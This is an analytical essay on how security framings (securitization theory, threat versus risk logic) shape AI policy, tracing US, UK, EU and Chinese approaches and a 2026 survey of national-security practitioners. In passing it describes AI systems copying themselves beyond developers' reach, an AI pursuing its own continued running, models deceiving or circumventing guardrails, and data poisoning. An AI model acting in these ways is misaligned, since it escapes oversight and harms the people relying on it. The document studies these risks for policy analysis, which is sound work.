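# Security framings of AI risk: how they shape policy and whether they fit transformative AI

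## What is a security framing of AI risk?

A security framing of AI risk describes the risk as a threat that somebody must defend against. It specifies who is under threat, from whom, and what response the threat justifies. "Terrorists could use AI to make a biological weapon, so the government should control who can use the strongest models" is a security framing. "Hiring software turns away good applicants, so employers should audit it" is not, because it describes a harm and a remedy but no attacker to defend against.

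Most such framings come from the security communities, the officials, officers, analysts and researchers who work on defence, intelligence, arms control, biosecurity or cybersecurity. They usually describe AI risk as misuse by an adversary, as a new weapon or as a race with a rival state. Many AI researchers also worry that very capable AI systems could slip out of human control with no adversary involved. Governments tend to base laws, budgets and agencies' duties on whichever description prevails, so a government that prepares only for hostile users may have few tools for dealing with a loss of control.

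A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. The term is relative, so a rule for "frontier models" covers different systems each year unless its drafters set a numerical threshold. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be at least comparable to those of the industrial revolution. This definition leaves open whether one system or millions cause the change, and whether the change is good. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, expects both extreme risks and extreme benefits from the same technology.

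Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. An example would be a program that copies itself onto machines its developers cannot reach, whether or not anyone intended it to. A malfunction that an engineer can end by shutting the program off, such as deleting the wrong files, does not count.

Analysts also differ over how to measure the size of a disaster. In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers sort crises by how well states can cope with them. A catastrophic event requires the highest level of state response and is at first unmanageable or mismanaged. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in the irreversible collapse of civilization or in human extinction. They advise national security officials to focus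 on catastrophes, which they consider nearer and less speculative. Their scale is itself a security framing because it measures harm by the strain on the state.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

An older tradition in international relations took threats to states as given and mostly military, and treated security studies as the study of force. In 1998 Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde offered an alternative in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the main book of what scholars call the Copenhagen School. They argued that an issue becomes a security issue when somebody presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued, and an audience accepts that and allows a response outside normal politics. They called this process securitization.

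Suppose a defence minister tells parliament that a hostile state's AI will soon be able to track the country's nuclear submarines, and asks for the power to take over private data centres without the usual hearings. The minister is the securitizing actor. The country is the referent object, the theory's term for whatever needs protection. The existential threat is the loss of the nuclear deterrent, parliament is the audience, and the power to take over data centres is the exceptional measure. Until parliament agrees, the minister has made only a "securitizing move". Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde likened such statements to promising or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act.

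The audience is the least developed part of the original theory. *'Securitization' revisited*, a 2016 survey of the field by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, finds that the 1998 book says little about the audience and gives only vague criteria for when it has accepted a threat. There may also be several audiences at once. The survey cites Paul Roe's work on the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to win the moral support of the public but got the formal agreement of Parliament, which was enough to act. Securitization of AI could likewise succeed with a legislature, or a few of its committees, while most voters are unconvinced or unaware of it.

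Later scholars, many of them grouped as the Paris School, doubted that issues become security issues mainly through dramatic speeches. Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, calls the Copenhagen account the logic of exception and adds a logic of routine, in which bureaucrats and security professionals make something a security issue through everyday practice. In the account of the sociologist Didier Bigo, the central figure in this work, police officers, border guards and intelligence officers came to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking under one heading, which crowded out other ways of seeing them, such as through social inequality. *'Securitization' revisited* adds the cases of shared European Union databases, which drew new officials into security work, and waiting zones inside airports, which look like emergency measures but rest on ordinary laws.

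Bourbeau thinks each account is incomplete. The logic of exception doesn't explain slow build-up. The logic of routine doesn't explain turning points well, and it offers little help in distinguishing a security practice from any other administrative one. He suggests two ways to combine them. A speech may start the process and routine then entrench it, or the routine may come first and a speech justify it later. An AI policy could develop either way. In the second case, a weapons-control office might add AI models to its existing checklist without an announcement, and a minister might defend the arrangement in public only years later.

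### "Constructed" does not mean "unreal"

Securitization scholars often write that political actors construct threats. They mean that people put a danger into the category of security and could have put it in another. The danger itself can still be real. A lethal virus, for example, kills people whether the health ministry or the army leads the response.

Rita Floyd has developed a theory of when securitization is morally permissible. In *Symposium introduction*, she argues that one can study how people construct threats without rejecting real ones outright, and that only real threats can justify the rule-breaking that securitization involves. She sets five conditions for starting it. The threat must be objective and existential, what is being protected must be worth protecting, judged by basic human needs, and the actor must sincerely intend to protect it. The expected good must exceed the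 expected harm, and securitization must have a better chance of working than less harmful alternatives, including ordinary politics.

The criminologist Ian Loader, replying to her in the same symposium, compares the study of securitization to the study of moral panics because critics in both fields tend to assume that the alarm is inflated without showing it. The opposite mistake is to assume that a security response suits an AI danger because the danger is real. Floyd's last condition is a separate test, since how likely the harm is and whether treating it as a security matter would reduce it are different questions that need separate evidence.

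### Threat logic, risk logic and ordinary politics

Security language can describe threats or risks. *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry's 2012 article on climate politics, distinguishes threats, which are direct causes of harm, from risks, which are the conditions that make harm possible. One can defend against a threat, but a risk has no enemy to defeat, so the response is to govern the conditions, perhaps indefinitely.

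*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies this idea to American texts on AI and adds ordinary politics as a third possibility. Its scheme, adapted from work on climate adaptation, is roughly as follows.

| | How it describes the problem | What it asks for | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat logic | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Defence against an outside threat | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and action without the usual constraints |
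| Risk logic | Conditions that could lead to harm | Better governance and more resilience | Precaution, including safety margins |
| Ordinary politics | A matter that people can measure, adjust and govern | The greatest overall benefit | Trade-offs against other goods |

One study coded twenty-five texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation accounted for 20.32% of the coded passages and militarization for 1.60%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation accounted for 3.34% and militarization for 10.67%. The study classed a 2024 State Department statement on AI and development as ordinary politics because it described no threatening party and nothing in need of protection.

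These counts measure vocabulary, so they are evidence of securitizing moves but not of whether any audience accepted them. A commission on national security was also always likely to write about the military. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute much of the difference to institutional mandates, and they leave open how much it also reflects which president was in office.

Both security logics have drawbacks. Threat logic lets governments bypass normal decision-making and pull resources away from other needs, while risk logic can spread a low, permanent sense of insecurity through daily life. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk logic, and in the long run ordinary politics, because they think both leave more room for international agreement. They point out that governments don't need a security argument to make AI developers report their training and test results, since drug makers and aviation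 firms already follow similar rules. But they concede that AI would probably have to be securitized before governments could register, monitor and control every system above some level of capability. Anyone who believes that transformative AI calls for controls that strict therefore has a reason to want the security label despite its drawbacks.

### When the thing to protect is humanity

The referent object, the thing to be protected, need not be a state. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) observed that securitization theory had dealt mostly with a middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat each other as friends or enemies. They proposed the term macrosecuritization for securitization above that level, where the referent object is larger than a state, for instance humanity.

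Macrosecuritization can use either threat logic or risk logic. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read it as threat logic because it ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war and demands urgent action. The statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, also have humanity as their referent object, but they use risk logic because they call for research and prudent international governance. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* frames security at the national level instead. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, wrote of protecting the "free world", led by the United States, from rivals such as China.

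The two levels tend to suggest different behaviour. Gideon Futerman's forum post *Against Aschenbrenner* associates national securitization with power and defence, and the securitization of humanity with collaboration, mutual restraint and limits on sovereignty. States have an advantage as referent objects because they have a definite "other" to define themselves against, which humanity mostly lacks. The political scientist Nathan Sears blamed great-power rivalry for past failures of macrosecuritization, and his *Existential security* (2020) proposed a security policy built around the survival of humankind.

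National and global aims sometimes coincide. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears bioterrorism at home and makes its AI companies limit what their models can do in biology, which would make every other country a little safer too.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Securitization theory concerns how people describe danger, but researchers also sort AI risks by how the harm comes about. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) starts from the division between misuse and accidents, which was already common in the field. Misuse is harm that a person or group deliberately causes with an AI system, such as a fake video made to disrupt an election. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. The obvious remedy for misuse is to deter malicious users or deny them access,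 while for accidents it is to make systems more reliable and easier to understand.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which arises from incentives and relations between actors, even when no one acts maliciously and no system malfunctions. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. According to a prominent but disputed interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization, which helped cause the war even though the trains ran as designed. AI could have a similar effect if it made nuclear forces easier to find. A state that feared losing its missiles might escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive and no AI system took part in the fighting.

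Their test is whether a different choice by a single person or firm would have greatly reduced the danger. If so, it is fair to call the danger misuse or an accident. If the danger would have stayed about the same, its cause is structural.

Real cases mix the categories. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

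Nobody intended that death, but people knowingly accepted the danger, so it is unclear whether to call it an accident. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post by the AI researcher David Krueger, one commenter placed this sort of negligence between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, replied that the word "accident" does not excuse anyone when a company deploys a product, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The labels are rough, but they are useful for checking which causes a proposed remedy would address.

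### One model, four descriptions

An AI model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws can help engineers repair them or help intruders exploit them. Four people could accurately describe such a model in the following ways.

| Description | Protected object | Threat | Responsible institution | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist's tool | The public, and the hospitals and power grids it depends on | A small group that uses the model to break in | Police and domestic cyber-defence agencies | Checks on who may use the model, refusal of attack requests, quick repair of flaws |
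| A rival's weapon | The state and its military position | A foreign government that builds or steals such a model | Defence ministry and intelligence services | Secrecy, export controls, a faster national programme |
| A faulty product | Customers, and other people whose systems the model reaches | A defect that leads the model to damage systems it was only meant to inspect | Product-safety regulator and courts | Tests before sale, incident reports, liability, recall |
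| A danger to humanity | Humanity | AI systems that exploit flaws to escape human control | States acting together through a treaty or an international body | Common limits on building such models, with mutual inspection |

The model is the same in every row, but the remedies conflict. An agency worried about terrorists wants every flaw repaired quickly, everywhere, while an intelligence service worried about a rival may prefer to keep some flaws secret and use them. The rival-state description also gives a government a reason to build a stronger flaw-finding model as soon as it can, which the treaty in the last row would restrain.

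Some measures fit several rows of the table. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government ordering AI companies to guard their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) so that China cannot copy them. The same protections also keep criminals from getting the weights.

The faulty-product description hardly counts as a security framing because it has no attacker, but it is familiar to security analysts. Arnold and Toner (2021), for example, warned in *AI Accidents* that even the most advanced AI tools can fail unpredictably, and listed weapons platforms alongside cars, hospitals and power plants as places where such failures could be damaging.

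None of the four rows explains why the model went on sale when it did. Its maker may have cut testing short because a competitor was about to release something similar. Suing the company would leave other companies under the same pressure. A testing rule that bound all the competitors could ease that pressure, while a national race against a foreign rival would increase it.

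## How did AI become a national-security matter?

AI entered American defence policy as a problem with the military's own weapons. On November 21, 2012, the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) calls it the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive's definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted the following week, covers any weapon that can select and attack targets on its own once activated.

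The stated purpose of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was to make failures less likely and less harmful, especially those that lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks nobody meant to make. Designers had to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Any weapon outside a few permitted uses needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before deployment. One permitted use was intercepting a sudden attack on a base or a crewed vessel, provided that people supervised the system and it didn't select humans as targets. The deputy secretary of defense could waive the review, except for the legal part, if there was an urgent military need.

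In the directive, the department listed enemy cyberattacks as one cause of failure alongside human error, malfunctions and coding mistakes. In the main policy section it warned of losing control of a weapon "to unauthorized parties", but in the annexes it often wrote only of losing control, and it also told testers to look for unanticipated behaviour. This was risk logic, with the armed forces as both the source of the danger and the body responsible for managing it.

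Campaigners wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published a report on them two days before the directive came out. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, wrote that the directive looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of the campaigners' demand. Diplomats took up the question in UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles but no ban. A paper from CNAS (2021) proposed seven more, again to prevent unintended engagements and loss of control. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the original directive, has almost the same stated purpose. The campaigners and the Pentagon both saw the danger in the weapon itself, though the campaigners wanted to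 protect civilians and the Pentagon wanted to protect its commanders' authority over force.

### Rivals and criminals

In 2017 attention turned to who else might have AI. In July China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In September Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will rule the world", and in January 2018 the US National Defense Strategy named AI a key technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a briefing for members of Congress, begins with these three events.

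Greg Allen and Taniel Chan had published a study with the same title at Harvard's Belfer Center in 2017, written for Jason Matheny, then head of the US intelligence community's advanced research agency. They wanted to preserve American technological leadership, support peaceful uses of AI and reduce catastrophic risk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Allen and Chan's prediction that AI would revolutionize national security, and that governments would consider extraordinary measures like those of the early nuclear decades.

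Meanwhile, AI researchers were working on their own account of the threat. In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met for a workshop at Oxford. A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) described how criminals, terrorists and governments could use AI to do harm. Its 26 authors included Allen and people from OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and CNAS.

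Brundage and colleagues argued that AI makes attacks cheaper by doing work that used to require skilled people, so more people can carry them out, more often and against more targets. One example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a deceptive message for a particular victim. Attackers once had to choose between sending a crude message to thousands of people and researching a few of them carefully, but automation makes it possible to send tailored messages to thousands. Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks that humans could not manage unaided, such as directing a swarm of thousands of tiny drones, and attacks on AI systems themselves, for instance by corrupting the data they learn from.

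*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers threats to the security of individuals, groups and societies, which it divides into digital, physical and political security. The political category includes mass surveillance and targeted propaganda, and the paper describes these dangers as greatest in authoritarian states. The attacker could therefore be the victim's own government, a possibility that later American texts mostly leave out.

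*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered only deliberate harm, using technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It left accidents to the existing literature on AI safety and excluded races in which competing groups neglect safety, although it called such threats "real, important, and urgent". Allan Dafoe, one of its 26 authors, published an essay on structural risk with Remco Zwetsloot the following year, so the omission was a deliberate choice of scope. But someone who read only the 2018 report would have seen AI risk as a matter of deliberate attacks.

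Brundage and colleagues drew many of their recommendations from computer security and biology. They suggested paying more attention to red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and to confidential reporting of flaws. They also asked researchers to consider assessing risks before publishing, or giving outsiders access to a model only through a central provider. One of their precedents was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists promoted a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

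In the conclusion they turned briefly to far more capable systems. They noted that other writers had already discussed accidents with such systems at length, and stressed instead that someone might hack a powerful system and give it dangerous new goals. Safety researchers had long worried about capable machines with the wrong goals. When a person gives the machine those goals deliberately, the problem becomes one that a security agency can work on.

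### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, through the annual defence authorization act, to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its security and defence needs. The mandate also mentioned ethics and the risks of military use, but competitiveness and technological advantage came first. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. The other members included Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle and Matheny.

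NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) identifies two things to protect: America's military superiority and its role as the world's engine of innovation. It describes the threat as AI arriving amid renewed competition between great powers, above all with China. The commissioners acknowledged that AI's effects could range from benign to existentially threatening, but they chose to focus on "narrow" systems built for particular tasks rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. By March 2020, NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) described the commission's purpose as helping the country "win the AI competition".

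The final report appeared in March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort" in future conflicts and expected states, criminals and terrorists to use them. They called for a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, an academy to train digital civil servants, perhaps $35 billion for chip manufacturing and $40 billion for AI research. They wanted military and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They compared the cost to that of the interstate highways and said this was no time for fears of deficit spending.

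Jodi Xu Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the commission thought the United States could compete with China without ending joint research or all trade in technology. Schmidt and Work also welcomed racing together with partners towards goals such as new vaccines. Even so, they wrote that America "must win" the competition with China.

It is hard to say how many minds the commission changed. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* noted that the national press had largely ignored the final report, while senior officials read it with admiration. It also said the report supported a view that leading policymakers in both parties already held. If so, the commission turned an existing belief into a programme with a budget, which required only a small audience.

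### What each side had to offer

Security officials needed people who understood the technology. Schmidt and Work called the lack of skilled staff the government's most conspicuous AI deficit. Researchers who feared catastrophe had that understanding but little access to government. Defence and intelligence budgets are very large, and officials can spend them on addressing a danger more easily once somebody has explained why it threatens the nation.

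The commissioners came close to describing this exchange in 2019, when they wrote of a "convergence of interests and concerns" between national security officials and the people developing AI or studying its ethics. They reasoned that everyone wants safe, robust and reliable systems. That is true, but a general may want reliability so that a weapon can be fielded sooner, while a safety researcher may want nobody to field it until there is much better evidence that it is reliable.

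Some of the gains are visible. Matheny ordered the 2017 study and then joined the commission. In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to a taskforce that recruited AI safety researchers and became the AI Safety Institute. Motives are harder to establish. Brundage and colleagues may have written about misuse because they thought it was the nearer danger, and they said they also wanted to avoid delays to AI's benefits. Officials took up some of the researchers' ideas more readily than others. The commission adopted the 2018 report's concerns about hackers and terrorists but postponed the question of AGI.

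### Extinction and Bletchley

That question came back in 2023. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined leading academics in signing the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. They wanted to protect humanity from AI itself. Two months later the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned a Senate committee about loss of control, which he thought could become possible within a few years. He was especially concerned about an AI whose goal implied keeping itself running. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a co-author of the 2018 report, told the same committee that autonomous systems could be misused or "simply make catastrophic mistakes". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects both statements.

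In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) gives equal weight to "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control". Its signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They named no enemy, and they promised shared scientific work and risk-based national policies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, another of the 2018 report's co-authors, welcomed the declaration in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) as evidence of an international consensus.

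Policymakers in Washington found it hard to balance concerns about misuse and loss of control. Biden's executive order, signed days before the summit, made developers of the largest models report on their training and tests. In 2024 four senators, Romney, Reed, Moran and King, proposed a framework for "extreme AI risks". In the passage that Wasil and Durgin quote, the senators warn that foreign adversaries, terrorists and less sophisticated actors could misuse AI, and that it could help develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons, but they don't mention loss of control. Another group of senators did ask committees to assess how likely AGI was and how dangerous it would be. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common either view was in Congress.

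### Other routes to the subject

Britain initially paid more attention to loss of control than the United States did. Its 2021 National AI Strategy already recognized a long-term risk from AGI that does not share human aims. The government set up its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025, it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and placed more emphasis on crime and national security.

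The European Union first approached AI as a matter of product safety and fundamental rights. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, and its AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, exempts systems for military, defence and national-security purposes. Lawmakers added duties for the most capable general-purpose models during the negotiations. The EU could therefore regulate a dangerous model without first calling it a security threat.

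The Chinese government's own authority was among the first things it sought to protect from AI. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 security standard for generative AI whose drafters warned against content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages national unity. Providers must suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. The drafters also told providers to be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, concerns that many Western safety researchers share. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported risk-based testing and UN discussions about an international institution.

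### Counting the words

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure differences of this kind within the United States. They marked passages in twenty-five texts, including articles from CNN and *The New York Times*, with thirty codes such as "threat" and "adversary". They took most of the codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

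"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic". "Regulation" appeared with "catastrophic" 19 times and with "adversary" once. In these texts, at least, writers who had an enemy in mind seldom discussed regulation, and those who discussed military uses did not discuss catastrophe.

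The table adds a third government document and two more codes to the comparison of Biden's order with the commission's report. A dash means no figure was given.

| Code | Biden's 2023 order | NSCAI report | Congressional Research Service report (2020 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 42.24% | – | – |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% | – |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% | 43.7% |
| Adversary | – | 5.5% | 6.21% |

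The last column is a reason for caution. The Congressional Research Service's report has by far the highest share for militarization, but its subject was military AI, and the Service informs members of Congress rather than campaigning for policies. Similarly, a high share for regulation is unsurprising in an executive order, which exists to give agencies instructions.

It is also unclear from the article which NSCAI report they coded. Their reference list gives the interim report of November 2019, but they count 696 references to China. The interim report has only 96 pages, so that would mean more than seven references on every page, including the bibliography, and its opening pages average fewer than one. The count would fit the 756-page final report of 2021 much better, and the percentages probably come from that report too.

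Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells picked government documents that explicitly connected AI with national security, technological risk or emerging threats, so their sample cannot show how much official discussion of AI concerned security. They did include texts that complicated their argument, and they classified two of the twenty-five as ordinary politics. But they don't list all the texts or report a check by a second coder. Their numbers are good evidence that two vocabularies existed inside one government, but weak evidence of how widespread each was or of a trend.

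They could not tell how much of the contrast came from institutional mandates and how much from who was president, because most of their threat-based texts date from Trump's first term and most of their risk-based texts from Biden's. If they coded the commission's final report as their main example of threat language, that example came out about six weeks after Biden took office, which would weaken the presidential explanation. Trump's return to the White House provided another test of the two explanations.

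### "Winning the race"

On January 23, 2025, three days into his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025). It opens with a quotation in which Trump calls it a national security imperative to keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). In this framing, the threat was that a competitor, primarily China, would take away American dominance.

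The study's leading example of risk language came from Biden's White House, but under Trump the same office described AI as a race. An institution's mission therefore cannot fully explain how it describes AI. The president also matters, at least in an office the president controls directly.

The remedy had also changed since 2021. Schmidt and Work wanted to compete with China through public spending and new government bodies. The Action Plan proposed to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" so that private companies could move faster. Securitization theorists usually expect a threat to justify extra powers for the state, but here it justified fewer rules for AI developers. To address misuse, the plan also called for tests of frontier models for cyber and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) dangers. Competition with China still set the overall direction until June 2026.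 That month, after models had circumvented their guardrails and Anthropic's Claude Mythos had proved highly proficient at finding software flaws, Trump issued an order on voluntary government review of frontier models and a memorandum on military AI. Klare reads the order and the memorandum as a more cautious turn.

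## What do security professionals believe about AI risk?

Governments choose what to publish in official documents, and the officials who draft them may have worries that don't appear there. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, conducted between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Misuse was their leading concern, but the median respondent also saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. These findings count against the assumption, which people often make, that security communities think only about misuse.

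### Who answered

About 87% of the respondents were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Of these, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 21% in intelligence agencies. They included retired generals and former under secretaries.

The respondents were also unusually interested in AI. IST invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and paid $150 for a completed survey. Of those who answered, 85% already worked on the risks and opportunities of AI, and 55% named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, while 16% named cybersecurity and 15% named CBRN. The results therefore describe security people who work on AI, all in the United States, and may not hold for an ordinary officer or analyst. In the foreword, retired general Jack Shanahan and IST chief executive Philip Reiner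 write that they chose the sample size to avoid bias in either direction. But sample size can't prevent bias from recruitment, because a thousand people from the same networks would lean the same way.

Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment fell in the 40–60% range. The median was 5% among AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in a large survey, though differences in wording and date explain some of the gap. IST picked people for their expertise, so its sample is probably less extreme, but nobody has measured by how much.

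The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey and partnered with IST on it, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. High estimates of the risk of losing control of AI help the case for such a ban. IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and nothing in the results suggests interference, but the funder's position is a reason to look closely at how the questions were worded.

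### Misuse first, with company

Respondents ranked what they considered the three greatest threats from AI to US national security. Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, was in the top three for 72% of them, and automated disinformation for 51%. Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI were each in the top three for 39%.

Misuse was less prominent in answers about the armed forces. The top concern was that AI would speed up operations beyond human commanders' control, which 62% put in their top three. Autonomous weapons that kill without human authorization came second by average rank, ahead of the fear that adversaries' AI would erode American technological superiority. Among the 42 people who answered a section on nuclear weapons, 62% chose faulty or ambiguous AI recommendations as a top-three risk, and 62% chose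 automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, in decisions made under time pressure. In their written comments, they feared an accidental nuclear war more than a deliberate strike. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons reflected a similar worry.

### Control and catastrophe

The median estimate of the chance of AI operating outside human control was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters at both ends, so few respondents may have believed in a figure near the median. Most respondents (87%) put the chance at 10% or higher. They were also divided on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI. Of the 42 people who took the cybersecurity section, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its assigned task in cyberspace, and 48% said this depended entirely on implementation.

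How to interpret the result depends on what respondents thought "outside human control" meant. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues paraphrase the question in those words, while the web summary, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, adds that there is "no way to regain it". That phrase brings the question close to the definition in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which requires no clear path to regaining control. If the question lacked that phrase, some respondents may have counted an AI agent that merely works for days without supervision. The web summary also wrongly states that 33% of respondents expected the scenario, when 33% was the median probability.

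Respondents were much less pessimistic about mass death. When asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26% put the probability at 10% or higher, and 40% put it at 5% or higher. A majority put the chance of extinction from AI within fifty years below 1%.

Suppose someone gives loss of control a 33% chance within ten years and such a catastrophe less than a 5% chance by 2050. That person must believe that a loss of control would have at most about a 15% chance (0.05 divided by 0.33) of killing that many people by 2050. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't report how often the same person gave both answers, but the totals suggest that many respondents pictured a loss of control that most people would survive.

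Of the 56 survey respondents who gave concrete answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the most risk they would accept for the benefits of leading in AI, 61% put the risk at or above their limit. About 25 chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, 9 chose the same range for both, and 22 chose a lower one. Only 45% therefore put the risk clearly above their limit, although a heading in the appendix uses the word "most". The calculation leaves out the other 55 respondents, half the sample. Some of them had declined to name a limit, as 24% of those asked said they were too uncertain. Among those who did name one, limits ranged from below 1% to 20% or more.

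### Timelines

The median respondent expected AGI in 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The survey defined AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median date for superintelligence, which would significantly surpass humans in all domains, was 2038, though twenty people said AGI would never lead to it. A few respondents commented that neither term was useful for policy.

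Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that these dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but one of the two forecasts they cite is for "weakly general" AI, a lower bar. The Forecasting Research Institute, where two of the survey's four authors work, questioned its own panel of AI experts between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The median date in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* was 2050.

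That panel used a much stricter definition. The AI had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel's date was for when most panellists would agree that AI had met this definition, assuming that happened before 2100. The eighteen-year gap is therefore weak evidence that security professionals expect faster progress than AI experts do.

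### Red lines and institutions

Respondents agreed far more about particular uses of AI than about probabilities. Almost all (96%) said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said that AI should not autonomously control the systems that command nuclear forces. Smaller majorities supported red lines against AI starting military action that could escalate between states (70%), using lethal force without human authorization (56%) and being used in mass surveillance (52%). While the Pentagon was pressing for faster adoption of AI, 61% of respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and 10% opposed it.

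Most of these red lines limit what people may hand over to a machine, so they would offer less protection against a system that took control without being given it. On speed versus safety in general, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.

Respondents had little confidence in institutions. When asked for the biggest gaps in defenses against AI threats, 59% named speed of response and 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks. Several wrote that the government can't test AI systems independently and has to rely on what companies claim. Respondents worried more about the lack of international norms for military AI than about any other diplomatic risk, yet they rated international coordination the least effective way to prevent a catastrophe.

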